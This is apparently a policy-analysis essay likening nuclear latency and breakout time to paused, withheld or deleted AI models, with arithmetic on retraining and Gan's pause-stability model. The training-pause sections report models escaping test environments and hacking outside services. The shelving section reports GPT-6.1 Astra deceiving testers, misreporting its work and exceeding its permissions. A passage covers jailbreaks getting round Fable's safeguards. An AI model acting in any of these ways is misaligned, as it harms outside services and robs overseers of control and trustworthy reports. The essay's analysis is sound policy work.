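In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) studies episodes in which states used the threat of proliferation to win concessions from the United States. He finds that this works best at a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much. A state with only a research laboratory cannot make a believable threat. A state on the verge of a bomb can, but others may doubt its promise to stop and may prefer sanctions or an attack to a deal.

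### Statistical studies of latent states

A broader test requires knowing which states had the relevant plants and when. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* covers 253 plants built between 1939 and 2012, and records whether each had a military purpose, received foreign help or may have been built in secret. Fuhrmann and Tkach, who counted 31 latent states in these data, found that such states were less likely to be targets in militarised disputes, incidents in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

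Mehta and Whitlark reached nearly the opposite result in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017). Using a different research design and focusing on violent disputes, they found no significant link between latency and being a target. They also found that latent states were more likely to start disputes and to face American sanctions, and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence".

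Other results are more favourable to latent states. *Influence without Arms* uses statistics and twenty case studies, and finds that latency can strengthen deterrence and increase influence but can also provoke conflict and arms races. *Atomic Ambiguity* uses data on diplomatic events and finds that countries with openly declared, laboratory-scale enrichment or reprocessing received more cooperative approaches from the United States. This finding fits Volpe's idea that a modest, visible programme gives a state something to bargain with, but it does not show whether the same programme would deter an enemy.

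### The strikes on Iran

Iran was very close to having enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb when Israel and the United States attacked it in June 2025. They attacked again in February 2026. This is the clearest recent failure of latent deterrence, and the nuclear programme was a large part of the reason for the attacks.

Mehta and Whitlark predicted that latency was more likely to harm Iran than to help it. Events have matched their prediction, although they were writing about an Iran still bound by the 2015 agreement. Volpe's account also fits, since by 2025 few people in Washington or Jerusalem would have believed an Iranian promise to stop short of a bomb. Iran may still respond to the attacks by building a bomb, and because it has shut inspectors out of the bombed sites, its attackers cannot be sure they have not provoked it into doing so.

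Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* reports some observers' conclusion that Iran should have finished the bomb, but doubts that nuclear weapons protect their owners so well, citing a Ukrainian operation against Russia. Other nuclear-armed states have also been attacked. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. But those attackers wanted limited territory and did not try to overthrow the Israeli or British government, so these examples do not show whether a bomb would have protected Iran.

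### Why the studies disagree

The reasons states build enrichment plants can also affect how often they are attacked. A country with dangerous neighbours has more reason to want a plant, so latent states may suffer more attacks even if latency protects them. A rich, peaceful country may build one for its power stations and suffer few attacks for reasons unrelated to latency. Statisticians can adjust for wealth and past conflicts, but a government's private fears are much harder to measure. Latency that comes from civilian power programmes may become more common. According to RSIS, countries are considering their own enrichment plants as insurance against fuel shortages, partly because the United States will ban Russian uranium from 2028.

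Researchers also define latent capacity differently. Some count a small laboratory, while others might require a plant that could supply a weapon. Secret plants are a particular problem because they cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about them. Studies measure different outcomes too, so if a state avoided invasion but attracted sanctions, one study would record a benefit and another a burden.

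With only 31 latent countries, a few unusual histories can change the result. A dataset may contain thousands of annual observations, but observations of the same country, such as Japan over forty years of latency, are not independent tests. Successful deterrence is also hard to detect. Nobody invaded Japan in those years, but Japan had an American security guarantee, and there may have been no planned invasion to deter.

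Latency could have real effects that cancel out in the average. Suppose it cuts the yearly risk of attack from 4 to 2 per cent for half of the countries and raises it from 4 to 6 per cent for the other half. The average stays at 4 per cent, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that latency makes no difference. If Volpe is right about the sweet spot, the data may contain a similar pattern. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) warned that very little is known about latency.

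### What stability would require

Simple arithmetic shows when rebuilding first would be worthwhile. Suppose country A starts secretly and needs *a* weeks to produce a weapon. Country B notices after *d* weeks, starts at once and needs *b* weeks. A then has a monopoly for *d* + *b* − *a* weeks, and other countries have *a* − *d* weeks to respond before A's first weapon is ready. The numbers below are only illustrations.

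| A's rebuilding time | B's rebuilding time | Delay before B notices | Time to respond before A's first weapon | A's monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 1 week | 3 weeks | 1 week |
| 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | None | 4 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 1 week | 1 week | 7 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 26 weeks | 4 weeks | 22 weeks | 4 weeks |

When both countries need the same time to rebuild, A's monopoly lasts only as long as its rebuilding went undetected. Unequal rebuilding times are dangerous even with good inspection, as the third row shows. Slower rebuilding does not shorten the monopoly, but it gives diplomats months to prevent it. This favours Schell's dismantled warheads over Mazarr's stored ones, provided that inspectors can detect rebuilding early and that no country has hidden a finished weapon.

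A short monopoly is dangerous only if A can use it to stop B from rebuilding or to force a surrender. Three bombs would achieve little against forty well-protected sites, but they could be decisive against a single assembly plant. Missile defences could also make a small first arsenal less useful, but if A has them, they could block the few weapons B manages to rebuild. Müller would therefore keep each country's defences too small to stop the combined missiles of the others.

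These conditions can conflict. Inspectors need to know where every site is, and Schelling noted that inspecting warhead stores would make it impossible to keep their locations secret from an attacker. A country that hides its sites protects them better, but its rivals can no longer tell whether it has started to rebuild. Burying known sites avoids some of this conflict but is expensive.

Equal readiness is also harder to arrange among many countries. Ten latent powers would form 45 pairs of possible rivals, before counting alliances. A country that sped up its preparations to match the fastest would alarm all the slower ones.

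## Kinds of paused and withheld AI capability, and how fast each comes back

When two rivals can both rebuild a weapon, the gain from starting first depends on how long each needs. How quickly an AI developer can restore a capability depends mostly on what it kept when it stopped. A developer that has only blocked a function for some users can unblock it within minutes, while one that has deleted a model and every copy of it has to train a new one.

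In 2026 the American developer OpenAI twice stopped training its strongest models and shelved another before release. The US government also cut off access to two models from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. The length of these pauses is a poor measure of restoration time. Breakout time for uranium is the minimum that a state in a hurry would need, but a pause can last longer than a restart requires. A developer that restarts after eleven days needed at most eleven, and it may have spent nearly all of them on repairs and tests that a less careful developer would skip.

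The table therefore separates the shortest plausible time from the time that passed in 2026. The shortest times are rough estimates that assume the developer still has its staff and enough chips.

| What the developer did | What remains | What restoring takes | Estimated minimum | Time that passed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked a function or some users | A model in service | Changing filters or access rules | Minutes to hours | 18 days under a US government order, then about a day |
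| Kept a finished model unreleased | Weights | Loading the weights onto chips and opening access | Hours to days | 27 days for GPT-6 Astra |
| Stopped a training run | Checkpoints, code and data | Resuming from the last checkpoint, then finishing the run | Minutes to days to resume, longer to finish | Two weeks, then 11 days |
| Left knowledge out of a model or removed it | A working model that lacks the knowledge | Further training | Often short for suppressed knowledge, longer for knowledge the model never had | No known case |
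| Deleted the weights | Code, data and staff | Training a new model | Weeks to months | No known case |

### Functions blocked by safeguards or access rules

Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for ordinary customers and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. According to Lupa.cz's *Anthropic znovu zpřístupnil Fable a Mythos*, both have the same core, but Fable adds safeguards against misuse. Anthropic says Mythos is very good at finding critical software flaws, which helps both people who repair software and people who attack it. Anthropic could give Mythos to another customer just by changing that customer's access.

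OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, classed the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level under the company's safety policy. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to open the most advanced functions to a small group of testers first, and later to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. It also measured Astra's hacking ability with Daybreak Blue access instead of the default settings, so the published scores describe a capability that ordinary customers aren't supposed to have.

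Users can sometimes restore a blocked function themselves by tricking the model, which is called jailbreaking. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's separate filters may have caught some of the requests that Astra did not refuse, but for any that got through, restoring the function took as long as writing the request.

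A US government order to Anthropic shows how quickly someone outside a company can block its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and required the company to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available, and the order did not bar American employees from using the two suspended ones.

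Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Lupa.cz, the warning came from experts at Amazon. Anthropic replied that the method had uncovered only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. If so, suspending Fable kept little from attackers, who could use another model. But Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and it later acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

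The government let some approved organisations back into Mythos 5 in late June. It lifted the remaining controls on the evening of 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic introduced a new classifier that screens for attempts to exploit software flaws, and restored access gradually across its platforms. Anthropic also agreed to give the government early access to future models whose improvements might affect national security.

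The 18 days thus went mainly to negotiation and a new filter, and the technical work of restoring the models took about a day. Anthropic needed the government's permission to end the suspension. The speed of restoration would matter more if Anthropic had imposed the suspension itself and could have ended it at will. The order worked only because Anthropic runs the models on computers it controls. If it had published the weights, as some developers do, customers could have kept running their own copies.

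### Finished models kept unreleased

A trained model that nobody is running is a set of files. OpenAI's older security post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, notes that staff need only decrypt and deploy these files to use the model. Restoring access for a few employees might take hours. A public release takes longer because the developer also needs enough chips to serve millions of people, but a company that had already planned a launch would have most of them ready.

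OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra for several weeks in the summer. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing some of the model's development, possibly the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models over cyber risks. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily. OpenAI said it would release Astra eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first report.

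During the delay, OpenAI strengthened Astra's refusals and added monitoring that can stop the model if it seems to be doing something unauthorised. OpenAI could probably have released a less protected Astra much sooner, so a withheld model doesn't necessarily take 27 days to restore. A developer under pressure from a competitor might choose the faster release with fewer protections.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI said on 28 September it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor. In internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform without checking back. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, calls this a cancellation,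 which sounds more final, but the difference matters little in practice while OpenAI has the weights. The company reportedly kept the base model for further training.

How soon GPT-6.1 could come back depends on the version. The version that failed the tests could be run now, despite its faults. One that meets OpenAI's standard does not exist yet, and nobody outside the company can say how much training it would take. A regulator worried about a reckless release, or about thieves stealing the weights, should use the faulty version's much shorter restoration time.

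OpenAI's decision also concerned release, not necessarily use by its own staff. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which implies that a model could miss that bar and still be acceptable for some internal work. If OpenAI's researchers use GPT-6.1 to help build its successor, the model is still in service even though its release was shelved.

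### Training runs stopped with their checkpoints

Engineers routinely restart interrupted training runs. In 2024 Meta reported that during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, the run stopped 466 times, mostly because of unexpected faults. The chips still did useful work more than 90 per cent of the time, so each interruption lost less than 17 minutes on average. Engineers would want to check a run more carefully after a pause of weeks, but the checks would be unlikely to take as long as the pause.

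Reinforcement learning can be slower to restart after a security failure. The model practises by writing and running programs and using other software, so the developer has to supply computers where it can do this safely. If the model has found a way out of those computers, restarting from the checkpoint would give it another chance to escape. Both of OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 followed such failures, and much of the delay came from rebuilding the practice environments.

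The first failure was in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume.

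OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the pause on 18 August, after it had ended, without giving its start or end date. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to gather evidence for restarting the large run. OpenAI prioritized safety research when moving work to the more secure computers.

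OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new security and safety requirements were in place, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI described the large run as "planned" in its first post and as "restarted" in its second, so it is unclear whether the run had begun before the pause. This hardly matters for restoration time, because reinforcement learning follows the main training and even a run that never started has a checkpoint to start from.

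Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the August measures as requiring substantial engineering work and delaying research. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needed extra computing equal to roughly 20 per cent of the compute being monitored. OpenAI also made short pauses part of its normal procedure. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A rule requiring developers to report every pause would therefore have to distinguish stops of an hour from stops of a month.

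The second training pause followed an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI also stopped internal inference, so its staff could not run the most advanced models for their own work. The Tribune quotes the company as saying it resumed both on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September.

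OpenAI's October restart came with the condition that its most advanced models now train without access to the live internet, using stored copies of web pages instead. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, this will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but the company did not say what those safeguards would look like. Outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI has met such a standard, and OpenAI can change it without asking anyone.

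The September pause was shorter than the one in August but covered more because it included the company's own use of its models. Customers kept access to OpenAI's existing products during both pauses. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing or limiting some of their work, but neither was stopping.

It is also unclear whether either pause reduced OpenAI's total computing. Astra's training run used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Leaving that many chips idle is very expensive, so a developer that stops one run has a strong reason to use them for another. A pause that doesn't cover every large job may therefore change what a developer trains without reducing how much it trains.

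OpenAI announced the October restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anyone who relied on the company's announcements would have learned of the restart 22 days late, twice the length of the pause. OpenAI broke no promise by waiting, but a rival that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have stayed paused three weeks too long.

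### Knowledge left out of a model or removed from it

A developer can also try to make a model that lacks a dangerous kind of knowledge, either by suppressing the knowledge after training or by keeping the relevant texts out of the training data. Suppressed abilities can often return with little further training.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data seems to last longer than adding safeguards afterwards. For *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit group, and the UK AI Security Institute trained language models on data without texts relevant to biological weapons. The models performed about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also withstood more than ten times as much later training on the missing subject as models with safeguards added after training. Anthropic reported a more modest result the same month. Filtering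 the training data reduced a model's score on questions about weapons of mass destruction, measured above random guessing, by about a third, with little effect on its useful abilities.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small by current standards, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science. *Deep Ignorance* also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering therefore protects less when a model can search the web, because it might find that information by itself.

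How hard an omission is to reverse also depends on who is trying. A thief with a copy of the weights would have to find suitable texts and train the model on them. The developer may still have the texts it filtered out, and the chips and staff to train on them. Filtering therefore protects better against outsiders than against a developer that changes its mind.

The approach also suits some subjects better than others. Relatively few texts deal with making biological weapons, and most users will never miss them. Hacking is much harder to leave out because it draws on the same programming knowledge that makes a model useful for writing and repairing software. That may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their models' hacking skills instead of trying to build strong models without them.

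### Deleted weights with code, data and staff retained

To delete a model, a developer has to find and erase every copy of the weights, including backups, old checkpoints and copies in other data centres. A checkpoint from late in the training run is nearly as good as the finished model, so missing even one can cut the restoration time from months to days.

If the developer erases every copy of the model, it still has the code, the data and the people who trained it. Retraining might take weeks or months, probably less time than the original project, because the staff already know which settings worked and which experiments failed. The new model would have different weights, since training involves a lot of chance, but it would probably have similar abilities. The developer could also train it partly on any text it had kept from the old model.

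Deleting a model's training data along with the model can make it harder to restore. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from users' photos. The company also had to delete the photos and videos of users who had closed their accounts, so it could not simply train the same models again. This remedy would be weaker against the developer of a large language model, because such models learn mostly from web pages and books that the developer could collect again.

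Developers have little reason to delete a strong model voluntarily. They would lose the product of an enormous amount of computing, and competitors could not easily confirm that no copy was left. Deletion can also hinder safety research. If OpenAI erased GPT-6.1 Astra, its researchers could no longer run new experiments on it to find out why it had deceived its testers.

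## How long an AI breakout would take

Breakout time for uranium is the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. AI has no such natural unit, so anyone who gives a breakout time for it has to specify the starting point and endpoint, who is doing the work, and which chips and methods they have.

The starting point for measuring breakout time depends on what a developer kept, since it can load a shelved model but has to retrain a deleted one. The endpoint might be when the developer has remade one banned model, when someone has a model that can help make a biological weapon, or when a country has overtaken its rival, and these events could be years apart.

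How long a breakout would take depends on who attempts it. Someone who has stolen the weights has no training left to do, while a rival firm without them must work out the training methods for itself. A government could also pool the chips of many companies. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an American national project could assemble the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. By comparison, the leading AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips each when *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) was published.

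### Retraining a deleted model

Suppose a treaty requires a developer to delete a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, but lets it keep the code and data. The time needed to train a replacement is:

time = calculations ÷ (number of chips × calculations per second per chip × utilisation)

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in a number format common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so a real run achieves only a share of that speed, called utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, 200,000 chips do 8 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second and finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ calculations in about 72 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about four years.

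Better training methods also shorten the time a breakout would take. The table assumes that each year of research cuts the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds. This is a rough figure, and the true rate could be much higher or lower.

| H100 chips | Original methods | After one year of better methods | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 years | 16 months | 5 months |
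| 100,000 | 145 days | 48 days | 16 days |
| 200,000 | 72 days | 24 days | 8 days |
| 500,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days |

These numbers are only an illustration. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how much compute they used to train their closed 2026 models, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for Astra or Fable. The answer also depends on the number format used in training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion calculations a second in a less precise, 8-bit format. A developer that could train in that format at the same utilisation would need about 37 days instead of 72.

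The table also covers only the main training run. The developer would still have to repeat the later reinforcement learning and the tests, which could add weeks or months. At the other extreme, the national project Epoch AI describes could do about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations in 100 days, a rate fast enough to finish the example run in four hours. Engineers probably couldn't spread a single run of this size over so many chips, but a government with that much hardware would not be short of computing power.

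A treaty that orders deletion without limiting chips therefore gains little time against a large developer. Capping the developer at 10,000 chips gains far more, but one year of improvement in methods cuts the four years to less than one and a half.

### A cap that keeps danger years away

If a developer can retrain a model in weeks, a treaty that bans only dangerous models may leave too little time to respond. A proposal from September 2026, written before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, would instead copy the 2015 agreement that kept Iran about a year from a bomb's worth of material. Developers could keep a model only if a skilled, well-equipped team would still need two to three years to develop a gravely dangerous one from it. Under the proposal, a model is gravely dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or can help someone carry out a biological attack.

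The cap is measured in years because AI models help to build their successors. A team that starts 80 per cent of the way to a dangerous model has better tools than one that starts at 60 per cent, so it may finish the model before anyone notices. A permitted model could therefore be harmless in itself but still too close to a dangerous one.

The author contrasts this with uranium, where each kilogram takes the same work to enrich. But a 60 per cent cap on enrichment would be a poor safeguard, as would a cap on AI just below the danger level, for a similar reason: hardly any of the work would remain.

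An authority could keep the same margin by allowing stronger models with fewer chips, or weaker models with more. In the author's example, allowing GPT-6 with a given number of chips might leave the same margin as allowing the weaker Fable 5 with twice as many. The authority would also move the cap as circumstances changed. If someone leaked a training method that was 20 per cent more efficient, it might order developers to delete their best permitted model and go back to the previous one. If someone released the weights of a model above the cap, nobody could recall them, so the authority would reduce the number of chips each organisation could hold.

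Most of the numbers in the proposal are guesses. The author wants at least one real year of warning, admits that a year is somewhat arbitrary, and asks for two or three because any estimate could be badly wrong. The author also personally believes that self-improving AI is one to two years away at the present pace, and suggests, on gut instinct, deleting at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The chip ratio and the 20 per cent leak are invented examples.

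Deletion alone would probably fall short of the target, even by the proposal's figures. The proposal estimates that the best models with published weights are six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. If all the closed models were deleted and only the published ones remained, the time needed to reach self-improving AI would grow from 12–24 months to 18–32 months. Limits on chips would have to provide the rest of the delay, and they may not be very effective. If research speed grows only with the square root of compute, as some economic models assume, halving the number of chips would slow research by about 30 per cent, and doubling the breakout time would require giving up three quarters of them.

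Measurement is the larger difficulty, because there is no equivalent of the separative-work formula for calculating how far a model is from improving itself. The authority would have to order companies to destroy very expensive products based on a forecast, and the companies would have strong reason to dispute that forecast. A wide margin makes errors in the forecast less dangerous, because a breakout expected to take three years still leaves time to act if it takes one, but it doesn't make the order easier to enforce.

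### How growing compute shortens the warning time

A margin can also shrink while everyone obeys the rules. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how this could happen in a pause between two countries that both keep adding chips. In Gan's scenario, the leader is six months ahead and has an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need 18 months to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes these figures from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit group that also published *AI 2040*, a plan for a US–Chinese pause.

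The follower makes progress through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods. Call the speed of its own research *a*. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, which Gan writes as δ. If the leader halts, the gap *G* shrinks by *a* + δ*G* a month, and solving that equation gives the time until the gap is zero:

catch-up time = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a)

Copying slows as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. If copying starts out 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research and closes 13 per cent of the gap each month, the formula gives about 12 months for the follower to catch up. That is twice the six months it would need if it kept its initial speed, so a leader that halts has more time than its lead suggests. But Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and chose the copying rate to fit it.

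If both countries stop trying to build stronger models but keep adding chips, the gap between their models stays the same, but the follower could close it faster. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so potential research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after one year does its own research twice as fast, and one that starts after two years does it four times as fast. With 2*a* and 4*a*, the formula gives catch-up times of 8.2 and 5.1 months, down from 12. The full model, in which research also accelerates during the catch-up, gives 8.61 and 5.74 months.

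A detection standard that works at first can therefore fail later. Inspectors who need ten months to discover a secret programme would find it in time if the cheating started on the first day of the pause. If it started a year into the pause, the follower would overtake the leader before they found it.

The remaining question is whether the two countries would pay for faster detection. Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1 for an open race and 3.2 for a secret advance that the other side fails to answer in time. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both return to the race, which is worth 1 to each. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 per cent, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5, the value of restraint.

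Suppose monitoring produces findings at an average rate of *m* a month. The chance of at least one finding within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw), so reaching 32 per cent requires *m* = 0.383/*w*. Halving the window doubles the rate needed. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and a country will not accept a reduction greater than 1.5, the amount by which it prefers restraint to a race. The rate can therefore be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month.

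At that rate, the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months when the pause has lasted 18.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after monitoring costs | Value of a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | 1 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | 1 |
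| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | 1 |

After month 18.9, more monitoring could still deter cheating, but the burden on each country would outweigh the pause's benefit to it. Both would rather race, so voluntary cooperation fails even though neither has cheated and the gap between their models has not changed.

### Testing Gan's assumptions

The 18.9-month date is not a forecast. Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he also chose the cost of monitoring himself. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8, close to the end of the planned three-year pause. If it costs twice as much, cooperation cannot begin. The date moves forward to month 14.8 if a country needs one month to restart its programme after an alarm, and to month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months.

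The result also depends on the follower being much weaker than the leader. In the main example, the follower's own research produces only as much as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would. A follower with equal compute that was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months from the first day, which is already below the critical window. An agreement could then start only if monitoring were cheaper. This weakens the case for expecting two evenly matched powers to find it easiest to agree.

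Here too, "deterrence" means only that cheating is unattractive. Under the minimum monitoring needed for that, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, a risk few governments would accept. By Gan's formula, cutting the chance of success to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Even with the most monitoring the two countries would pay for, about half of first-day breakouts would succeed. A cautious government would therefore refuse this agreement long before month 18.9, and perhaps at once.

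The most important assumption is that overtaking the leader is decisive, and Gan concedes that it may not be. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader stays paused for the full 36 months. The follower passes the leader's frozen position after a year, but then it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace. When the leader restarts, it overtakes the follower and finishes first, in month 39.6. If victory means reaching the final milestone first, no follower breakout succeeds in the main example and the 18.9-month limit has no basis.

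The limit makes sense only if a temporary lead is enough, for example because the follower could use a better model to cripple the leader's computers before the leader recovered. That is possible, but it would need a separate argument.

Gan also tests the much higher risks of catastrophe in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where an immediate race ends in disaster 80 per cent of the time. At first, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, so its threat to restart would not deter one. Safety research makes a race less dangerous as the pause continues, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

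The shrinking catch-up time is the part of the model that holds up under these tests. It depends only on the follower's research capacity growing while the models stay frozen, much as Iran's breakout time shrank while its uranium stock grew. A treaty could keep the catch-up time from shrinking by freezing chips as well as models. Gan treats the growth of compute as given, so he does not explore this option, though he notes that a pause might change how much companies invest.

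### The compute-overhang argument

Opponents of pauses often argue that a pause leads to faster progress once it ends. During the pause, companies keep buying chips to serve their customers, and researchers keep finding better methods. Developers can then use all of this at once to train a much stronger model than they could have before. This stored-up potential is known as compute overhang. Opponents worry that society would have to adjust to several years of progress in a few months.

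If compute doubled every six months and better methods cut the computation needed for training by two-thirds in a year, a developer that paused for a year would return with twelve times the effective compute and could complete the 72-day run from the retraining example in six days.

Gan's equations give a more careful estimate of how much time a pause gains. The table shows their results for a leader that would need 18 months at full speed to reach the final milestone.

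| Length of pause | Months needed after the restart | Month in which it finishes | Actual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 18.0 | None |
| 1 year | 11.2 | 23.2 | 5.2 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 | 30.5 | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 | 39.6 | 21.6 months |

On these assumptions, the critics are right that a pause delays the finish by less than the pause's own length. A one-year pause delays it by only five months, and after a three-year pause the developer does in under four months the work that would otherwise have taken eighteen. But every pause still causes some delay, because a developer that restarts has the same chips it would have had anyway and has done less research with them.

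Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on what people do during it. In Gan's simulations, which include the growth of compute, both countries continue safety research while they wait. A one-year joint pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 per cent, and a two-year pause cuts it to 7 per cent. Those figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. If both countries have to finish safely, the risk is 79 per cent with a two-year pause, compared with 99 per cent in a race. The starting risk is an input, so the figures show only that safety research can outweigh overhang under some assumptions.

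Governments could also end a pause gradually by raising the permitted level of capability in steps, which would stop developers from using all their stored compute at once. This works only while the agreement holds. If it collapses in a crisis, the worst time for a sudden jump in capability, everyone is free to use the whole overhang immediately.

In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one reader proposed the more drastic step of destroying many existing chips, along with the factories and specialised machines that make them. The reader guessed that, even if the agreement broke down, the world would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again. The economic damage would be enormous, including a stock-market crash and the loss of everything else those factories provide. The project replied that the idea was plausibly as good as its own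 plan, or better, but warned that a few hidden chips would then be worth far more.

Overhang matters little for pauses as short as those of 2026. If compute doubles every six months, it grows by about 4 per cent during an 11-day pause, the length of OpenAI's second.

### Plan A and the secret project

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to work out how long a cheat would need. The group was known for a 2025 scenario that ended badly, but it offered Plan A as a recommendation. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but can slow it down until the world is ready. The group estimates that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action and in 2040 under the plan.

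In this scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. In the early 2030s, companies continue to train stronger models under a ceiling that the two countries raise together. In 2035 the companies stop at about the level of top human experts, then use those models to make AI safer until they restart in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe this as a cautious decade that keeps the whole process reversible.

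The plan relies on each country knowing where nearly all of the other's chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author also wrote some of the plan's text, says the project expects the two governments to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A government that secretly trained AI on the other 1.5 per cent would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. This estimate is one reason the plan doesn't last longer.

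In the scenario, a secret Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. It may seem odd that cheaters would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence, when developers would have reached it about a year after the start of the pause if there had been no agreement.

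The project answers that compute drives most progress, and simple arithmetic partly supports this. The secret project has about a two-hundredth of the compute that would otherwise go to AI research. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, the secret project needs about 14 years to do what would otherwise take one. But no single company would have had all 100 million chips. Compared with a company that had a tenth of them, the secret project would be only four or five times slower. The estimate of a decade therefore depends partly on how much developers would have gained from each other's work in a race, and on how much a secret project could still learn from outside.

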